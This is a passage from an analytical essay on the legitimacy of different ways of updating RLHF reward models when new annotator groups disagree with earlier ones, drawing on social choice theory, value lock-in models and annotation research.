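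Under *authority*, designers must follow annotators' judgments because of who the annotators are, whether or not the judgments are right. Coyne compares the annotators to a small legislature, and requires that they be a random or representative selection of the public and that the company agree to follow their decisions.

Annotators can serve as both evidence and authority, much as people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because jurors are chosen at random. But annotators can't be both an extension of the company and an authority, because they have no independent say if the company selects them for agreeing with it and overrules them when they disagree.

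### Physicians, a new country and trained contractors

Coyne chooses among these models mainly by asking what would make an answer right. Suppose physicians join a pool of lay annotators who have been comparing answers about medication. The correct dose doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, so the physicians' labels are evidence about it, and they should count for more if physicians are more often right. When judges err independently on a question with two equally likely answers, the most accurate vote weights each judge by the logarithm of the odds of being right. The same formula sets a group's score margin in Bradley-Terry training. A physician who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five lay annotators who disagree with the physician and are each right 60% of the time, but not six. The formula doesn't depend on the annotation budget or the order of hiring. An update that overrules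 the lay annotators on doses doesn't violate any right of theirs.

The physicians' advantage is limited to medical facts. Patients also have a stake in how bluntly a frightened patient is told about a risk. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use patients as their example of indirect stakeholders, people whom a language model affects although they never use it, as when a physician uses one to write clinical notes. If only physicians compare such notes, the data contain no judgments from patients. A single label for the better answer also combines judgments about dose and tone. Coyne therefore recommends asking about separable qualities separately, with annotators suited to each.

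When annotators from a new country join, how to treat their judgments again depends on the question. Old and new annotators can both be right about whether an expression is offensive in their own country, and an average of their judgments may describe neither country. Coyne favors authority for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy even when the facts are clear. How much say the new annotators have then depends on how well they represent their country. The developer must also decide whether the relevant public is a country's residents, the product's users or everyone the answers affect.

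Bluntness, the disputed feature in the two-group example, is hard to classify. Coyne treats the choice between an excited and a neutral tone as style, which a company may decide because the product and the reputation are its own. But Coyne treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question of community standards. So if the newcomers merely enjoy gentle replies more, the company may disregard both groups. If a blunt reply counts as rude in their country, the newcomers know something about community standards that the incumbents don't.

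Contractors whom a company trains on its own guidelines are the simplest case. They apply the company's judgment, so neither old nor new contractors have a right to prevail, and the company can settle a disagreement by asking whoever wrote the guidelines. Coyne counts it as an advantage that this arrangement leaves the company clearly responsible for harmful answers. The arrangement also lets a few employees decide for everyone who uses the product.

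### The update methods as rules of decision

Developers usually choose an update method for its cost and accuracy. Each method also resembles a familiar way of making collective decisions and rests on an assumption about who has the right to decide.

| Method | Rule it resembles | Premise that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | A veto for the incumbents | Nobody may worsen what the incumbents already have |
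| Pooling, replay, penalties | Weighted voting | The weights match each group's rightful say |
| Separate heads | Separate jurisdictions | Each group's answers mainly affect that group |
| Merging | A compromise between two finished positions | Both groups would accept a point in between |
| Training on new data alone | Rule by the latest arrivals | The new judgments supersede the old ones |
| Filtering by the old model | An admission test | The old model can recognize a mistaken label |

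### The incumbents' veto

The best-known argument for vetoes comes from economics. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, argue that any rule short of unanimity lets some people impose burdens on others, who can neither refuse nor claim compensation. A rational person would want to live under unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Because it does, the same person may accept majority voting for many decisions. *The Calculus of Consent*, the book that contains the chapter, points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the time and effort of bargaining mattered. A company that settles every question itself has chosen something close to dictatorship. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) places Buchanan's ideal constitution somewhere between majority rule and unanimity. He did not conclude that every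 individual or privileged group should have a veto.

The argument for unanimity fits gradient projection poorly, because unanimity protects everyone and projection protects only the original annotators. Unanimity also allows a change that hurts some people if those who gain compensate them enough to win their consent. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, neighbors of a smoking factory could agree to a tax that pays for cleaner equipment. Any compensation from the new annotators would have to come from outside the model, because the old model already minimizes the original annotators' loss and no change to its scores could make up for a worse result on bluntness.

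Buchanan and Tullock also imagine people choosing a rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. If someone has a chance $s$ of being a newcomer, and newcomers supply a share $s$ of the pairs, pooling minimizes that person's expected loss. With a 10% chance of being a newcomer, the expected loss is 0.18 under pooling and 0.20 under a strict veto, which leaves the weights at (1, 1). With even chances, the losses are 0.5 and 1, respectively. The comparison assumes that people care about their average loss. A more cautious person might want both groups to have equal influence whatever their size. Either way, it is hard to defend a veto for the first group to someone who doesn't know which group they will be in.

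One could extend the veto to the newcomers. Rice (1991), in *John C. Calhoun*, describes a similar rule, the nineteenth-century American politician's "concurrent majority", under which each interest that a government action might harm would separately consent or refuse. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, reads Calhoun as wanting protection against existing policies as well as new ones. On that reading, the newcomers could veto the current weight on bluntness, and the incumbents could veto the opposite weight. But a reward model can't leave the disagreement unresolved, because best-of-N selection still has to show the user one reply.

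Rae objects that inaction is also a policy. In his example, a strict right of consent would let someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat even when giving it up would feed another person's sick child. A defender of vetoes can answer that blocking a change is a weaker power than imposing one. This is true where doing nothing leaves people alone, but the old reward model already shapes the answers that the newcomers' country receives. Early reviewers of *The Calculus of Consent* likewise complained that its emphasis on unanimity favored the status quo. The reply in the foreword is that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority rule, which defends the book's influence but doesn't answer the complaint.

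### Votes, jurisdictions and compromises

Pooling matches what someone who didn't know their group would choose only if each group's share reflects its number of people. In practice the shares depend on an annotation budget, the size of a replay buffer or the strength of a penalty, though a developer can correct this by reweighting. Permanent minorities are a harder problem. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. But a single weight on bluntness applies equally to replies about recipes, phone bills and condolence notes, so newcomers with a tenth of the vote may lose every time. They do win on local examples, which nobody opposes, and the pooled weight on bluntness moves slightly towards them. These gains help somewhat when the groups care about different things, but very little when most candidate replies differ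 only in bluntness.

Separate heads leave fewer questions to a collective decision. They also avoid a problem raised in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), which is that a unanimity rule protects individuals only by placing everything under collective control and then forbidding whatever somebody refuses to allow. A group with its own head needs nobody's permission. The assumption that a group may decide for itself fails when its answers affect other people, as the physicians' answers affect their patients, or when the question is factual and the answer is the same in every country, such as whether a dose is toxic. A developer could keep one shared score for facts and safety and use separate heads for taste and custom. Somebody must then decide which questions belong in each category, and people will disagree about cases such as a joke about religion. Each head also lets the majority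 within a group overrule its dissenters.

Nobody negotiates the compromise that merging produces. In the two-group example, no competent negotiator would agree to an equal merge, because it halves the weight on local examples without benefiting anyone. Defenders of merging can say that people should judge a compromise by its results, so if both groups find the merged model's choices acceptable, it matters little how the weights were set. This is a good answer when annotators supply evidence or extend the designers' judgment. It is weaker under the authority model, which requires the right people to have made the decision.

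Training on new data alone makes sense when a company has rewritten its guidelines, since the old labels follow instructions that no longer apply. In other cases, a fresh representative sample of everyone the model serves could claim the right to replace the old annotators' judgments, much as a newly elected parliament may repeal its predecessor's laws because the whole electorate chose it. Newcomers whom the developer recruited because the old pool lacked them can't make the same claim, since they represent only the groups that were missing.

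Filtering the newcomers' labels with the old reward model is legitimate under extension, as long as that model still reflects what the company wants. Under authority, it amounts to inspecting people's votes before deciding whether they may vote. A defender of filtering can reply that some labels express no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study in which people asked about the same political issues months apart gave nearly random answers. The paper recommends repeating questions, varying the wording and order, and excluding or discounting annotators whose answers show no stable preference. This test compares newcomers' answers with their own earlier answers instead of with the incumbents'.

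Even this test changes the outcome substantially. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing the same number of people at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the reversals. A developer who applies the test only to newcomers holds them to a standard that the existing annotators may never have met.

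### Does it matter who was asked first?

In the two-group example, orthogonal gradient descent favors whichever group the company hired first. If the newcomers had come first, the method would have protected both weights, because their pairs vary in both features. Later training on the incumbents' pairs would then have left the model at (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1). The two groups would have swapped their losses of 0 and 2, although neither group's judgments had changed. Pooling gives the same result in either order. Letting hiring order decide whose judgments prevail therefore needs a separate justification.

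Users get used to a model's answers and businesses build products on them, so a sudden change can do damage. This reliance is a good reason for temporary protections, such as giving notice, phasing in the change or keeping the old version available for a while. It is a weaker reason to give the old annotators a permanent veto, because they are mostly not the people who rely on the scores. The company paid them for their labels, and they may never use the product.

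The old labels are also accumulated evidence, and 9,000 pairs don't become uninformative when 1,000 new ones arrive. This is a reason to keep them in the training data. It isn't a reason to rank them above the new ones, because the newcomers' pairs would be equally informative if they had come first. The number of labels can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If $n$ annotators with the same training make errors whose pairwise correlation is $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

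$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. For 40 contractors and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight. Evidence about what a community finds offensive goes out of date as well.

The best argument for protecting old judgments is safety. If the reward model learned from the incumbents' pairs to score a refusal above instructions for making a poison, a developer may reasonably prevent any number of new labels from reversing that. The protection is justified by the potential harm, not by the age of the labels. If the first annotators had been lax and the newcomers careful, giving the incumbents a veto would preserve the lax judgments. The developer can instead protect specific judgments, whoever made them, for example with a separate safety score that the newcomers' pairs don't change. This requires an agreed list of what counts as a safety matter, and groups may disagree about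 that too.

### Value lock-in

Freedman describes the opposite danger, *value lock-in*. Suppose the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which helped to found AI as a field, had built an AI with the values of its time, and people had used it as widely as they now use chatbots. Those values would seem repressive today, but continued use of the system would hold society to them. Freedman adds that if every update requires expensive data collection and retraining, developers will postpone updates. Retraining on everybody's judgments, though careful, could therefore contribute to lock-in because it is expensive.

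Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the process with equations. Each person has values $V$, an assistant has a model $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would best suit current conditions. At every step the assistant closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between $M$ and $V$. The person moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$ and is also pulled a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $M$. Leave out random changes and the influence of neighbors, and let $E$ drift by $v$ per step. In the long run all three move at the same speed, and setting each change equal to $v$ gives

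$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, people lag three times as far behind as they would without the assistant. With $\lambda = 0.02$, they lag eleven times as far. If the assistant never updates, the gap grows without limit. Giving incumbents a veto would have the same effect on the disputed questions as setting $\lambda$ to zero.

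The model assumes that AI pulls people's values towards its own picture of them and that one set of values suits the conditions best, so it isn't evidence for either claim. There is some evidence for the first assumption. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, fell around the release of new model versions. The paper calls this partial support, which seems right, since users and their tasks may have changed at the same time. If AI does have this influence, new annotators' agreement with the old model is less reassuring, because they may have learned their preferences from models like it.

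Lock-in is a reason against permanent vetoes, but it doesn't mean the newest judgments should override older ones, since values can also change for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues mention a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that people whose values change should give some weight to their past, present and expected future selves. Applied to reward models, this would give old judgments some weight but no veto. The comparison is limited because old and new annotators are different people, and adding annotators from a country that nobody had consulted before doesn't mean that anyone's values have changed.

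### Can annotators speak for a population?

Referring to "the newcomers' view" assumes that the new group shares a view and that its annotators express it. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which several people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on a text. Two annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

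Groups can still differ on average. When Wang and colleagues prompted language models to reason about annotators' backgrounds, accuracy on individual labels barely changed, but the mean squared error in predicting all the annotators' average judgment fell from 0.191 to 0.128. They explain that averaging reduces the variance from personal differences in proportion to the number of people, while systematic differences remain. A few hundred newcomers might therefore represent a country's judgments, though one can't. Suppose 60% of the incumbents' population and 50% of the newcomers' would call a text offensive. With $n$ people from each, the standard error of the difference is about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap is twice its standard error with roughly 200 people per group. Fewer people per text are enough if the developer looks for the same pattern across many texts.

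The right sample also depends on its purpose. Its makeup should match the population's if it is meant to show a community's views or to have the authority to decide. Coyne argues that including a wide range of people matters more than matching the population's proportions when the aim is to find harms that outsiders overlook. A developer might then recruit many members of a group that makes up 1% of the public without having to give that group most of the votes on other questions.

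Even well-sampled annotators may not express their own views. Ziems and colleagues point out that people with power over annotators, such as project managers and clients, often choose which values take priority. Annotators in a new country who follow a foreign client's detailed guidelines are applying the client's judgment. Vague instructions cause a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If old and new annotators read the word differently, their labels will conflict even where they would agree about which reply is more informative. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person answers consistently. The developer needs to ask a clearer question before combining the labels.

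Simulating new annotators is cheaper than recruiting them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on three English-language tasks by telling language models a group's characteristics before they judged texts. This brought the models' judgments closer to those of the groups they already matched best but further from those of the others, so simulation is least suitable for the groups a developer is most likely to need. Even a perfect simulation would give the developer evidence of a group's judgments but not the group's authority, because nobody from the group would have decided anything.

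### Would publishing the rule be enough?

Halpern and colleagues object that reward training settles conflicts between people while obscuring how it does so. Freedman wants developers to combine preferences by an explicit rule that others can audit, debate and adjust. Publishing a rule addresses the objection about obscurity, provided that the rule covers the whole process. Saying that all groups have equal weight would mislead readers if an earlier filter had removed the new annotators' dissenting judgments. Publishing technical settings such as a penalty strength reveals little, because only in a toy model can they be converted exactly into each group's influence. Publishing how often the reward model matches each group's judgments, before and after the update, on pairs that both groups have judged would be more informative.

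*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, in which an opaque choice of respondents can amplify bias. The paper recommends releasing individual annotators' preferences. HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores, but its developers later added the individual ones. Outsiders can use such data to try other rules for combining preferences and see whose would have prevailed.

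A company's public description of its annotation can also misrepresent how it conducts the work, which Coyne calls *misattribution*. For example, a company might announce that people in 20 countries shaped its model but discard labels that contradict its own views. It would then appear to share responsibility with those people while keeping nearly all the control.

Even when a veto is announced openly, newcomers who learn about it may reasonably ask who chose it. Coyne accepts that the same question arises about the choice of rule. The choice of weights between groups or qualities can itself rest on the designers' preferences, on evidence or on somebody's authority. Buchanan and Tullock answer that people can accept decisions that go against them if they would all have agreed to the rule. A developer could ask annotators about candidate rules and show them how each rule would affect disputed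 pairs. Incumbents who know their position have a reason to prefer a veto, so the more useful opinions would come from people who don't yet know which side of the next dispute they will be on.
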